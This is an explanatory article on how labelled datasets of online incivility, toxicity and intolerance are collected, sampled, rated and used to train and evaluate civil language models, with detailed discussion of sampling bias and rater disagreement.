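# Training language models toward civil output with labelled datasets of online incivility

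## Incivility, and how a label can change what a model writes

Language models learn to write from text that people wrote, and much of that text is rude. To make a model more civil, researchers collect comments from news sites and social media, ask people to label the uncivil ones, and use the labels to change what the model writes. Most definitions of incivility come from scholars of political communication, who still disagree about them. Computer scientists built most of the datasets and software, chiefly to help websites moderate their comment sections, and they usually measured "toxicity", a related concept with its own definition. What "civil" means in a given model therefore depends on whether its labels captured incivility or toxicity.

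### One comment, four labels

*A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* (Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues, 2024) gives this example of a harsh political tweet: "are you really so stupid that you would defund this program?"

The tweet is impolite on any reading, because politeness is the ordinary code of manners and calling someone stupid to their face breaks it.

The tweet is also uncivil by an often-used definition from *Online and uncivil?* (Coe, Kenski and Rains, 2014), a study of newspaper comments. The study defines incivility as anything in a discussion that conveys an unnecessarily disrespectful tone toward the forum, its participants or the topic. It has five categories: name-calling, which means disparaging words for a person or group, such as "stupid"; aspersion, which means disparaging words for an idea, plan or policy; vulgarity, which covers profanity and other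 improper language; pejorative remarks about how someone speaks, such as telling an opponent to stop whining; and accusations of lying. Some scholars treat incivility as only a breach of politeness. Others reserve the word for threats to democratic values, and by that stricter definition the tweet is impolite but not uncivil.

Toxicity is the label in most datasets. The standard definition comes from Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives any short text a score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The software might not flag a tweet that a person would probably call toxic. Pendzel and colleagues found that Perspective, with a cut-off of 0.5, flagged only 43 percent of the tweets that their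 own raters had marked impolite.

The definition also has problems. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that the published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, whereas the instructions to raters required only one of the two. They also doubt that toxic comments drive people away, citing research in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

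Hate speech is the only one of the four labels that clearly does not fit. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition behind a widely used benchmark of hateful memes, which describes hate speech as an attack on people for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. "Attack" here means violent or dehumanizing speech, statements of inferiority or calls for exclusion. Insulting someone for being wrong about a budget does not meet this definition because it does not target such a characteristic.

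In practice, these labels are poor substitutes for one another. In *Developing a New Classifier for Automated Identification of Incivility in Social Media*, Davidson, Sun and Wojcieszak (2020) ran an existing program for spotting hate speech and offensive language on Reddit comments that their raters had labelled for incivility. It reached an F1 of 0.242, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score means that a program finds most of the comments raters marked and flags few others. Some of that failure may be because the program was built on Twitter data, so the score probably overstates how much the concepts differ. But Hartmann and colleagues report a similar result for Perspective on tweets from the US Congress, where its F1 against human labels for political incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any cut-off.

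### Harsh style and intolerant substance

All four labels mix, in different proportions, how a comment sounds and what it proposes. In *Beyond Incivility*, Rossini separates the two, treating incivility as a matter of tone and intolerance as a matter of substance. A simple test for incivility is whether removing the insult or swear word makes the comment civil without changing its content. The tweet about the program meets this test for incivility, because "Would you really defund this program?" is the same question without the abuse.

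Intolerance has no such removable part. It covers speech that derogates or silences people because of who they are, attacks their rights, or incites violence against them. Rossini's example is the view that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote. A speaker could express this calmly at a seminar without insulting anyone, yet it calls for stripping a group of its political standing. Rossini treats hate speech as a subtype of intolerance. The broader term is useful for cases like the welfare example because the memes benchmark's definition of hate speech does not mention poverty among its characteristics.

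Papers use the term "incivility" differently. Pendzel and colleagues call harsh tone "impoliteness" and use "incivility" to cover both tone and intolerance, so their incivility rates are not directly comparable with Rossini's.

The share of intolerant content that is civil in tone varies widely between datasets. Rossini's coders read 12,330 Brazilian comments on political stories, posted on Facebook and on news sites. They marked 37.8 percent as uncivil and 7.8 percent as intolerant, and 48 percent of the intolerant comments were civil in tone. Pendzel and colleagues had workers label 13,000 tweets, and about 85 percent of the intolerant ones carried no impoliteness label. Among the 2,030 memes that Herrmann and colleagues annotated, the share was roughly one in six.

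The material explains some of this very wide spread, since the memes came from a benchmark built around hateful content and the tweets from partisan arguments in the US. The rest probably comes from where coders drew the line. One of the training examples for intolerance in the tweet study reads "If you agree with democrats in congress, you are an anti-American commie". Under the scheme of Coe, Kenski and Rains, "commie" looks a lot like name-calling, so a different team might have labelled the tweet both intolerant and uncivil. There is no single rate for how often intolerance is politely worded, but even the lowest figure means that a label for tone alone would miss some intolerant text.

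Toxicity scores often pick up rude language and miss intolerance. When Pendzel and colleagues evaluated Perspective as a detector of intolerance, it flagged 18 percent of the tweets that raters had marked intolerant, and four out of five of its flags were wrong. *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a talk in which Rossini reported that, in tweets about immigration, profanity and insults drew the highest toxicity scores, while discrimination and hostility scored low.

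### Pretraining, fine-tuning, classifiers and rewards

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. It writes by picking a probable word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers inside the model, called parameters, which training adjusts.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the words that actually came next more probable. No one has to label the text. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the resulting "base model" as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any task. If the collection included comment sections, the model can continue a quarrel in the same tone.

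Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, but it trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples that people have chosen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a general model that developers train further on radiological images. For civility, each example might pair an angry message with a courteous answer.

Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model practises on its own output. It writes something, and a person or a program returns a single number, the reward. Training then shifts the parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. In symbols, the aim is

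$$\max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\theta}}[R(x)]$$

where θ stands for the parameters, x for a text the model writes with those parameters, and R(x) for the reward that text receives. The formula amounts to making the average reward as large as possible. No one needs to write a model answer, but someone has to supply an enormous quantity of rewards, and people are too slow and expensive to do it by hand.

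Researchers therefore use a classifier, a model that reads a text and returns a score, such as the probability that raters would call it uncivil. They often make one by fine-tuning a small pretrained language model on labelled comments. The classifier can then score millions of texts cheaply, including texts that no rater has seen.

### Five steps from a comment to a measured output

Using rude online remarks to make a model more civil takes five steps. The study by Davidson and colleagues illustrates the first three.

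1. Researchers collect comments. Davidson and colleagues sampled 5,000 from more than 9,000 Reddit communities, covering the years 2006 to 2019.

2. Raters judge them. Three undergraduates labelled 1,000 comments together, talking through their disagreements (mostly over sarcasm), and then divided up the other 4,000. About a tenth of the comments came out as uncivil. Where several people rate the same comment, a team can take the majority verdict or keep a soft label, the share who said yes. If three raters out of five object to the tweet about the program, its soft label is 0.6.

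3. A classifier learns to predict the judgements. The best of theirs reached an F1 of 0.802 on comments kept back for testing. When it flagged a comment, the human label agreed 94 percent of the time, but it missed about 30 percent of the uncivil ones.

4. Developers use the scores to change a generator, the language model whose writing they want to improve. They can drop high-scoring documents before pretraining, choose low-scoring examples for fine-tuning, or turn the score into a reward. Suppose the classifier gives one draft reply 0.8 and another 0.1, and the developer sets the reward at one minus the score. The drafts earn 0.2 and 0.9, and training makes replies like the second more probable.

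5. Someone measures the output. They give the changed generator a set of prompts, collect what it writes, and have a classifier or a fresh group of raters score the results. If the toxicity score has dropped, researchers speak of detoxification, whichever method brought the drop about.

Labelling mistakes carry over into later steps. Davidson and colleagues also trained a simpler and faster classifier, which marked "This is dope!" as uncivil, presumably because of the word "dope". This was one wrong label among many in their study, but in step four it would push the generator slightly and steadily away from slang. If the same classifier were also used for measurement in step five, the loss of slang would count as progress. Hartmann and colleagues found this loop in some of the field's most influential work, which used Perspective both to label the training data and to evaluate the systems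 trained on it.

### Judging other people's comments and writing one's own

Davidson and colleagues stopped at step three because they wanted to detect incivility in existing text. They ran their classifier on most of Reddit's comments from 2017, and it flagged 14.75 percent of those in political communities and 9.21 percent of those in non-political ones. Sadeque, Rains and colleagues (2019), in *Incivility Detection in Online Comments*, also classified existing text. They trained models to find name-calling and vulgarity in newspaper comments, then used the models to look for uncivil posts by Russian trolls.

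Moderation created most of the demand for such sorting. Perspective API's listed uses are giving commenters feedback, helping moderators review comments and letting readers filter what they see. Developers of language models then began using the same scores. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by how they used Perspective, 29 filtered training text with it and 61 used it to evaluate language models. The service's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but its labels and scores will remain in the datasets and models that researchers built with them.

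The same label can be used for both moderation and generation, but in different ways. A moderator decides whether to keep a single comment, while a generator chooses among countless possible replies. Many of those replies would earn a low toxicity score, including a courteous rebuttal, a vague platitude and a refusal to discuss the subject, and the score does not distinguish between them. Perspective also scores a short text without its context, so if a model quotes an insult because a user asked what someone had said, the quotation can be rated as rude as the original.

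Using a toxicity score to train a model instead of to moderate comments causes the most trouble with intolerance. When a moderation tool misses a politely worded attack on a group's rights, a human moderator may still catch it, or readers may report it. If the toxicity score is the model's only reward in training, nothing else corrects the error. The model would learn to drop the word "stupid" from the question about the program, as its developers wanted, but it could also earn nearly the full reward for writing politely that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote.

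## Collecting and sampling the comments

The simplest way to collect comments is to draw them at random and send them to raters. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, did this with 37,611 comments from the discussion pages of the English Wikipedia. Ten people judged each comment, which makes about 376,000 judgements. Only 0.9 percent of the comments, or roughly 340, were personal attacks, so finding each one took more than 1,100 judgements.

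A dataset this imbalanced is also hard to train on. A classifier that labelled every comment civil would be right 99.1 percent of the time. Razo and Kübler (2020) note in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* that classifiers tend to predict the majority class when there are too few abusive examples.

Uncivil comments are rare outside Wikipedia too. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets are abusive. Even discussions that have gone badly consist mostly of civil comments. Ferreira, Rafiq and Cheng (2022), in *Incivility Detection in Open Source Code Review and Issue Discussions*, found incivility in 7.25 percent of comments about rejected changes to the Linux kernel and 8.82 percent of comments in GitHub threads locked as "too heated". To get more training data, they made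 copies of the comments and altered them by swapping in synonyms and inserting, moving or deleting words at random, which added examples but no new forms of incivility.

In some places, incivility is common enough that a random sample would do. According to the University of Utah's *Are You Guilty of Posting Rude Comments to Online News Sites?* (2014), more than one in five comments on an Arizona newspaper's website contained some form of incivility. Pendzel and colleagues ran their classifier on 2.6 million political tweets from randomly chosen American users and classed 28.4 percent as uncivil, counting both harsh tone and intolerance. How rare incivility is depends a good deal on how broadly it is defined and how political the conversation is. Most teams want something narrower, such as personal attacks, or work with calmer conversations, so they have to search for uncivil comments. Their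 search method affects what kind of incivility they collect.

### Wikipedia: comments written around a block

Every Wikipedia article and user page has a talk page, where people discuss and complain about edits. Wulczyn and colleagues gathered the comments from both kinds of talk page for the years 2004 to 2015. They used the revision history, which keeps every past version of a page, because people usually remove personal attacks soon after they appear. They treated the text each edit added as a comment. They also filtered out bot messages and standard administrative notices, about a third of the original 95 million comments, which left 63 million.

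To find more attacks, the researchers sampled users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments that each had written around the time of a block. This was sensible because attacks cluster. In the 2015 data, 15.6 percent of the comments right next to an attack were themselves attacks, compared with 0.7 percent of those next to a harmless comment. The block-based sample contained 78,126 comments, of which 16.9 percent were attacks. This yielded about one attack for every 59 judgements, greatly reducing the labelling needed to find each one.

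The two samples together contain 115,737 human-labelled comments, and more than 97 percent of the attacks among them come from the block-based sample. Those attacks were made by people whom moderators caught, but Wulczyn and colleagues estimate that only 17.9 percent of attacks in 2015 led to a warning or a block within a week. People who attacked more often were more likely to be caught, so the sample leans toward repeat offenders, and presumably toward insults blatant enough for an administrator to act on. Yet almost 80 percent of the year's attacks came from more than 9,000 users who had made fewer than five each. The corpus therefore probably contains too few occasional sneers from otherwise patient editors, a kind of incivility that a polite language model might reproduce.

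The question put to raters, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?", narrows the corpus further. Raters could tick an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party, a quoted or reported attack, some other kind of attack, or none. The team had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among raters. The question covers only part of incivility as Coe, Kenski and Rains define it. Under their definition, someone who calls a proposed edit idiotic, or swears at nobody in particular, is uncivil without attacking a person.

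The team could not have ten people rate each of 63 million comments, so it trained a classifier on the labelled ones and used it to score the rest. It then used the random sample to choose a cut-off of 0.425, at which the classifier's false alarms equalled its misses, so that its count of attacks matched the raters' count. This cut-off works well for estimating how common attacks are, but less well for finding examples of them. According to the raters, 37 percent of the comments the classifier flagged were not attacks, and it missed the same share of the real ones. Anyone who used the flagged comments as examples of what a generator should avoid would include a lot of harmless text.

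The corpus later grew, and Chen and Yu (2025), in *When Large Language Models Do Not Work*, count 196,384 different comments in it, with separate labels for toxicity, aggression and personal attacks and an average of 10.9 raters per comment. The raters were unanimous on 48 to 59 percent of the comments, depending on the label. Most of the comments are civil, so the raters were probably often agreeing about plainly inoffensive ones.

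Chen and Yu also mistakenly describe the share of uncivil comments, 11.5 to 14.7 percent, as a natural imbalance that reflects how common incivility is on Wikipedia. The share is that high because the team that collected the dataset sought out comments from blocked users. In that team's own random sample, the rate of personal attacks was less than a tenth of that. Chen and Yu then trained and tested on a balanced version in which about half the comments are uncivil, so their results apply to a much higher rate of incivility than Wikipedia's.

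### Keywords and topics

An easier method is to search for words that tend to appear near abuse. This requires no moderation records and can produce a sample with a high proportion of abuse. The best-studied case is a set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, after searching Twitter for 17 words. About 35 percent of the tweets are abusive, and for some years researchers used this dataset more than any other to train detectors of abusive language.

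Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they were associated with abusive tweets. In a roughly random Twitter sample, the top ten were nearly all swear words, slurs and insults. In the sample collected by search, the list began with "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". The search had returned many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, a lot of them sexist, and hardly any non-sexist tweets about football.

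Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on these tweets and tested it on 500 new, randomly chosen tweets that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70 percent as abusive, though at most 5 percent were. When they deleted 25 non-abusive topic words from the dataset and retrained the classifier, its F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.75, so part of the original score had come from spotting the topic. A generator trained with such a classifier as its reward would learn to avoid mentioning football.

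A similar problem arose because two accounts had written more than 70 percent of the sexist tweets, and a single account had written 99 percent of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on this dataset by recognising one person's favourite topics, which doesn't help with anyone else's tweets. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author and adding random posts that contain the suspicious words, though they warn that adding these posts would not remove all of the bias from this dataset.

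Topic searches do have some merit. Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets by counting how many of the abusive posts in each contained a word from a list of abusive words. The rest expressed abuse in other ways, such as through stereotypes, jokes or sarcasm.

| Source | Posts | How the team chose them | Abusive | Abusive posts with a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia talk pages (extended corpus) | 312,737 | Random, plus blocked users | 9.6% | 76.9% |
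| Twitter | 59,357 | Random, then enriched | 14.1% | 75.9% |
| Various sites | 1,525 | Random, then enriched | 31.9% | 64.7% |
| Various sites | 3,438 | By topic | 14.3% | 51.3% |
| Twitter (the football tweets) | 16,165 | By topic | 35.3% | 44.4% |
| Facebook | 15,000 | By topic | 58.1% | 32.7% |

The topic-driven datasets contain much more quiet abuse, the category that would include politely worded intolerance. It is unclear why the other datasets contain so little. Open abuse may be more common on social media, or raters may notice it more readily. Either way, a team that wants examples of quiet abuse will probably have to search for them by topic and then add harmless posts on the same topics.

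### Civil Comments

The largest public corpus is Civil Comments, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw released in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). It has 1,804,875 comments written between 2015 and 2017 on independent and international news sites. Despite the corpus's name, raters labelled the comments for toxicity, following the Perspective API's guidelines and choosing between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic".

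The released data record toxicity as a soft label, the fraction of raters who found a comment toxic, which users of the corpus often convert to a yes or no. Razo and Kübler, following Jigsaw's documentation, counted every comment scoring 0.5 or higher as abusive. This puts a comment that four in ten raters found toxic in the same class as one that no rater did. About 8 percent of the corpus, or some 144,000 comments, counts as toxic, which is more than ten times the number of attacks in the original Wikipedia corpus.

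Borkan and colleagues built the corpus to study a fault in toxicity classifiers, which had learned to treat words such as "gay" as signs of toxicity because those words so often appeared in attacks. Raters also marked which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of the comments, choosing from lists of genders, sexual orientations, religions, races or ethnicities, and disabilities. Raters can identify mentions that a word search would miss, such as a reference to atheists as "people who do not believe in any god".

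Of the comments that mention homosexuality, 28.4 percent are toxic, compared with 15 percent of those that mention men. This difference comes from the people who wrote them, but a classifier trained on the comments without correction can learn to rate a comment as more toxic just because it mentions a particular subject. The identity labels do not show how often people discuss each group, because Borkan and colleagues used models trained on earlier rounds of labelling to preselect some of the comments and ensure that raters saw identities mentioned often enough.

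It is less clear how Jigsaw chose the 1.8 million comments. Razo and Kübler could not tell, and guessed that the method was closer to enriched random sampling than to a topic search. They needed to know because they were testing the findings of Wiegand and colleagues, who had compared six datasets. Those datasets came from different websites as well as different sampling methods, so the websites might have caused some of the differences. Razo and Kübler therefore drew both kinds of sample, 20,000 posts each, from each of two corpora, Wikipedia and Civil Comments.

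Their classifier's F1 for abusive posts on Wikipedia was 0.66 on the random samples and 0.52 on the topic-based ones, compared with 0.34 and 0.29 on Civil Comments. Topic-based samples were harder to classify on both sites, as Wiegand and colleagues had found, but the website made a bigger difference than the sampling method. The choice of topic also affected the share of abusive posts. In Civil Comments, a broad list of contentious subjects raised it only from 8.1 to 9.3 percent, while the single word "Trump" raised it to 13.6 percent.

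The conclusion that the source can outweigh the method seems right, but Razo and Kübler drew their samples from collections that other people had already filtered. Searching for topic words in a corpus full of blocked users' comments differs from searching Wikipedia itself, and it lowered the abusive share from 9.5 to 6.2 percent. Raters also answered different questions for the two corpora. The experiment therefore does not show that keyword searches avoid the football problem, which arose when a team collected fresh tweets.

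### A whole newspaper and 13,000 chosen tweets

Two smaller corpora are based on theories of incivility rather than on moderators' needs, and their comments were collected in very different ways.

For three weeks in October and November 2011, a research assistant for Coe, Kenski and Rains saved by hand all the articles in eight sections of the *Arizona Daily Star*, and the comments below them, one day after each article appeared. Waiting a day gave readers time to comment, but waiting much longer would have risked the newspaper taking the article down. The assistant collected 706 articles and 6,535 comments, and teams of trained assistants coded 6,444 of the comments for name-calling, vulgarity and the other categories. Because the team took everything instead of searching for particular comments, the proportions match those in the newspaper during those weeks, and the civil comments come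 from the same arguments as the uncivil ones. The corpus lacks variety, since it covers one city's readers for part of one autumn.

The comments were also poorly formatted for machine learning. Sadeque and colleagues received them as PDF files, with an identifying number drawn beside each comment but nothing to mark where a comment began or ended, or where it quoted someone else. They detected quotations by comparing each comment with all the earlier ones. Without this step, a person who quotes an insult to object to it would look like the person who wrote it. They recovered 6,175 usable comments.

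Collecting every comment makes rarity a problem again once the categories become specific. Comments without name-calling outnumber those with it by seven to one. For vulgarity the ratio is 35 to one, and the corpus has only about 170 vulgar comments. Some of these count as vulgar only because the coders included words as mild as "damn". Sadeque and colleagues compensated by giving each vulgar comment 35 times the weight in training. This stops the classifier from ignoring the category, but it also gives the quirks of those 170 comments a large influence on training.

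Pendzel and colleagues, by contrast, combined several ways of searching. They began with Twitter users who followed at least two accounts known for fake news, strongly slanted news or extreme positions in Congress, keeping a balance between left and right. A classifier identified 82,000 of these users' 885,000 recent tweets as political. The team took 4,000 of the political tweets at random, 2,000 from accounts that were new or unusually active, and 2,000 that Perspective had scored highly for abuse. Raters marked 28.9 percent of these 8,000 tweets as impolite but only 9.8 percent as intolerant.

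To find more intolerance, Pendzel and colleagues trained a classifier on the tweets already labelled intolerant, used it to pick the next batch for the raters, and repeated the process. In the 5,200 tweets chosen this way, the intolerant share tripled to 29.5 percent, while the impolite share changed little, at 22.5 percent. The finished dataset has 13,100 tweets, of which 42.3 percent are impolite, intolerant or both. In three earlier political datasets that they list for comparison, the uncivil share is between 10 and 26 percent, and none separates tone from substance.

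Combining methods kept the team from depending on any one of them, and leaving out topical keywords avoided another football problem. Only 1.8 percent of the tweets mention immigration, the sole subject of an earlier dataset with similar labels. The separate methods still distort the sample, though. Roughly two thirds of the intolerant tweets came from the rounds in which a classifier chose the tweets, and a classifier trained on known examples mostly finds similar ones, in this case hostility between Republicans and Democrats. The dataset could lack intolerance toward, say, disabled people without anyone noticing.

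Pendzel and colleagues took a precaution that other teams could copy. They recorded how they had found each tweet and kept those found with the classifier out of the test set, so that no model would be tested on tweets selected using a similar model. They did not exclude the tweets they had found with Perspective, which may have inflated Perspective's results when they later tested it on the dataset.

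### Replies, memes and machine labels

Most of these corpora are in English, and most present each comment alone. *BenCoDiC* (2026), a corpus of cyberbullying in Bengali discussions of political news, keeps the links between a post's caption, the comments under it and the replies to those comments, along with information about the users. It also lists earlier work in other languages, including a Dutch corpus of 78,387 posts and a Chinese one that labels individual comments within whole sessions. The evidence that classifiers benefit from this context is weaker than one would expect, given that "so are you" is an insult or a compliment depending on what came before. When Ferreira and colleagues added the previous message to each comment, their best model did no better.

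Context arguably matters more for a generator than for a classifier, because a generator always writes in reply to something. A corpus of isolated comments omits what provoked a rude remark and any calm replies to the same provocation.

Other recent teams have reused existing data instead of collecting their own. Herrmann and colleagues had three annotators apply a finer scheme, with three types of incivility and nine of intolerance, to memes that another team had selected for a different purpose. Relabelling gives better distinctions with less work than collecting new data, but it cannot add material that the first team didn't collect.

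*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) studies tweets by politicians, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead of human raters to label them. The model scored each tweet from 0 (civil) to 3 (most uncivil). The rubric in its prompt counted criticism of policies or performance as civil if it contained no insults, contempt, profanity or attempts to delegitimise an opponent. The model received no information about the politician's party or country.

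When labels cost almost nothing, the rarity of incivility is no longer much of an obstacle, because a team can score a million mostly civil tweets to find the few uncivil ones. But the labels then record how one model applied a rubric. The prompt also instructed GPT-4.1 to give a 0 to any tweet that was unclear or impossible to evaluate. That default is sensible for tracking a trend over the years, but in training data it would label veiled insults as civil, and a generator trained on those labels would not learn to avoid them.

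### Labelling curiosity and respect

*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) labels good qualities in comments as well as the faults that all of these corpora mark. A small group of raters labelled 11,973 comments from Civil Comments for six attributes, four of them good qualities. Curiosity means trying to clarify something or asking a question to understand a person or topic better. Respect means showing regard or courtesy toward views different from one's own. Compassion means showing concern or support for other people's feelings, and reasoning means making specific, well-argued points without disrespect or provocation. The other two attributes are alienation, which casts an opponent as inferior or as an outsider, and moral outrage.

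The attributes of civility that the team wanted to label were also rare. About 92 percent of Civil Comments is not toxic, so almost any sample would have provided plenty of examples if civility meant only the absence of abuse. But most comments on a news site seem to state an opinion without being either abusive or curious. Because random sampling was impractical, the team first scored the comments with a proprietary model and sent raters a selection with higher scores.

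As is usual with this kind of preselection, types of curiosity that the model did not detect were less likely to reach a rater. The team adjusted the selection as it went along. It set limits on comment length, and it dropped comments containing "Trudeau" or "Canada" because Canadian politics made up too much of the data. Batches with a lot of toxic text contained little compassion or reasoning, and raters who looked for them anyway agreed less about what they found.

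The difference between these labels and a toxicity score is clearest in single sentences. "Would you really defund this program?" contains no insult, and a toxicity classifier would probably give it a low score, but it might be a purely rhetorical question from someone with no interest in the answer. "What would happen to the people who use it?" also contains no insult, and it asks for something the writer does not know. A reward for low toxicity would treat the two questions almost alike, while a reward for curiosity would favour the second. People can also express moral outrage without abusing anyone in particular, as in one of the team's examples, "Plagiarism sickens me because its motive is vanity."

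The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. If someone replied to an opponent, "Damn, I hadn't thought of that, you may be right," the coders of the Arizona comments would have had to mark the reply as vulgar, even though it shows respect by Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' definition.

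## Who labels the comments, and how their judgements are combined

Whether a reply such as "Damn, I hadn't thought of that, you may be right" counts as uncivil depends partly on the instructions raters receive. Under the rubric used in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, profanity always raises the score, so the reply gets at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. A rater asked only for an opinion might not mind the word at all.

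### One standard or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "prescriptive" instructions, which set a standard, from "descriptive" ones, which ask for raters' opinions. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply the standard whether or not they share it. The rubric for politicians' tweets, for instance, gives "The policy failed" a 0 and "The minister is incompetent" a 2, and a tweet that quotes abuse to condemn it usually gets a 0. Descriptive guidelines make labelling a kind of survey, so two raters can disagree without either being wrong.

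Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 tweets, in three randomly assigned groups of 20. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

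Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.78 when they had detailed guidelines, 0.20 when they gave personal opinions and 0.15 when they had only a short definition. Asking a formal question and supplying a definition did not improve agreement, presumably because people fell back on their own views. The standard definition of toxicity is only a sentence long, so many toxicity labels probably reflect opinions more than they apply a rule, even though nobody designed the labelling as a survey. Röttger and colleagues call such data an "undesirable middle ground".

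A developer who wants a generator to follow a known policy on civility needs prescriptive data. Anyone can read the guidelines and challenge them, and when two raters disagree, the team knows either that someone misapplied a rule or that the rule needs work. Descriptive data are better for estimating how many readers, and which ones, would object to a comment, but they are expensive because a representative estimate for a single comment takes dozens or even hundreds of raters.

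Annotators can agree with one another and still be applying a bad rule. If a team writes its guidelines without consulting the targets of abuse, the guidelines may leave out things those targets would object to.

It would help if teams recorded the reason for each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters don't normally note which guideline they relied on, and proposes a method in which they do. Then a developer who decided that "damn" was harmless could discard the labels based on the profanity rule and keep the others. The experts who labelled memes for Herrmann and colleagues reviewed the ones they had disagreed on, which should give cleaner labels. But it would also help to keep the first answers, because the final labels alone don't show which items were hard.

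### Speaker, setting and provocation

Most corpora present each comment alone, so a rater who reads "You're the one who's lying" can't tell whether the writer started the quarrel or was answering an accusation. Raters who saw the earlier comment would presumably judge the reply more leniently.

In *Incivility Does Not Exist*, Vargiu, Nai and Garzia (2025) tested a similar expectation in an experiment with 1,884 Americans. Respondents saw pairs of fictitious candidates for Congress, each with four tweets. The last tweet insulted or ridiculed the other side, as in "Idiots, the lot of them! #Morons". The researchers varied what the other tweets revealed about the candidate and the campaign, and respondents rated the incivility of the attack from 0 to 100.

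Presenting the attack as a response to earlier attacks made no significant difference, but the tone of the campaign did. Respondents rated the same attack 3.6 points more uncivil when the campaign was full of insults, although the researchers had predicted that people would get used to insults and mind them less. Respondents also rated it 4.2 points higher when the candidate claimed to value strength above kindness than when the candidate put empathy first. Attacks by candidates from the respondent's own party scored 2.7 points lower than attacks by candidates of unknown party, and attacks by candidates from the opposing party scored 3.9 points higher.

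If raters react to comment threads in the same way, seeing a hostile exchange would make them label a reply more harshly. It is uncertain whether they would, because respondents read only a phrase mentioning the earlier attacks, not the attacks themselves. The researchers also suspect that describing a campaign as full of insults made people more alert to rudeness. Because party also had an effect, a team should hide the writer's party from raters unless it wants the labels to reflect the raters' loyalties.

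The study's title refers to its authors' view that incivility is a perception and not a property of the words. The experiment only modestly supports this view, because the speaker or setting changed ratings by just three or four points, against a standard deviation of 23. Most of the variation must have come from other sources, such as differences between the attacks and between the people judging them.

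### Raters' identities and attitudes

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of American raters judge the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest were neutral with respect to both groups. Five people from each pool judged each comment, for a total of 382,500 judgements.

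On average, the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and the difference between the control and African American pools was small enough to be due to chance. The gap was widest for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American pool.

The averages are close partly because the raters disagreed in both directions and the differences cancelled out. All five control raters, but none of the five African American raters, marked as toxic a sarcastic comment that said a suspect was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". The African American raters seem to have read it as mocking a double standard. The reverse was true of a comment complaining that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and the victims white, which all the African American raters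 and none of the control raters called toxic. Four of the five control raters, but none of the LGBTQ raters, marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic.

These were among the most extreme cases. On about 12 percent of the comments, the average rating of the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale. Even that figure probably overstates the effect of identity, since two groups of five raters from the same population would also sometimes differ by a point.

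Goyal and colleagues stress that 71 percent of the comments on which the pools differed widely mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which they agreed exactly. But the dataset was designed so that two thirds of its comments mentioned one of the two groups, so 71 percent is not far above average. Their recommendation to check whether members of a group read comments that mention it differently still seems sensible. A classifier trained on the control pool's labels gave a comment supporting gay marriage a score of 0.52, while one trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels gave it 0.12.

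Raters' beliefs seem to matter more than their identities. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. The posts were either anti-Black, vulgar or in African American English, with no overlap. The researchers then repeated the study with 173 people and 571 posts, some of which combined vulgarity with one of the other features.

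In the study with 15 posts, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. People who thought hate speech does harm rated them as more offensive, with a correlation of 0.45. The rater's race made less difference, with an average rating of 3.85 out of 5 among Black raters and 3.59 among White raters. The link with racist beliefs partly reflects an overlap between the scale and the posts. The scale measures, among other things, whether someone denies that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts says that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal.

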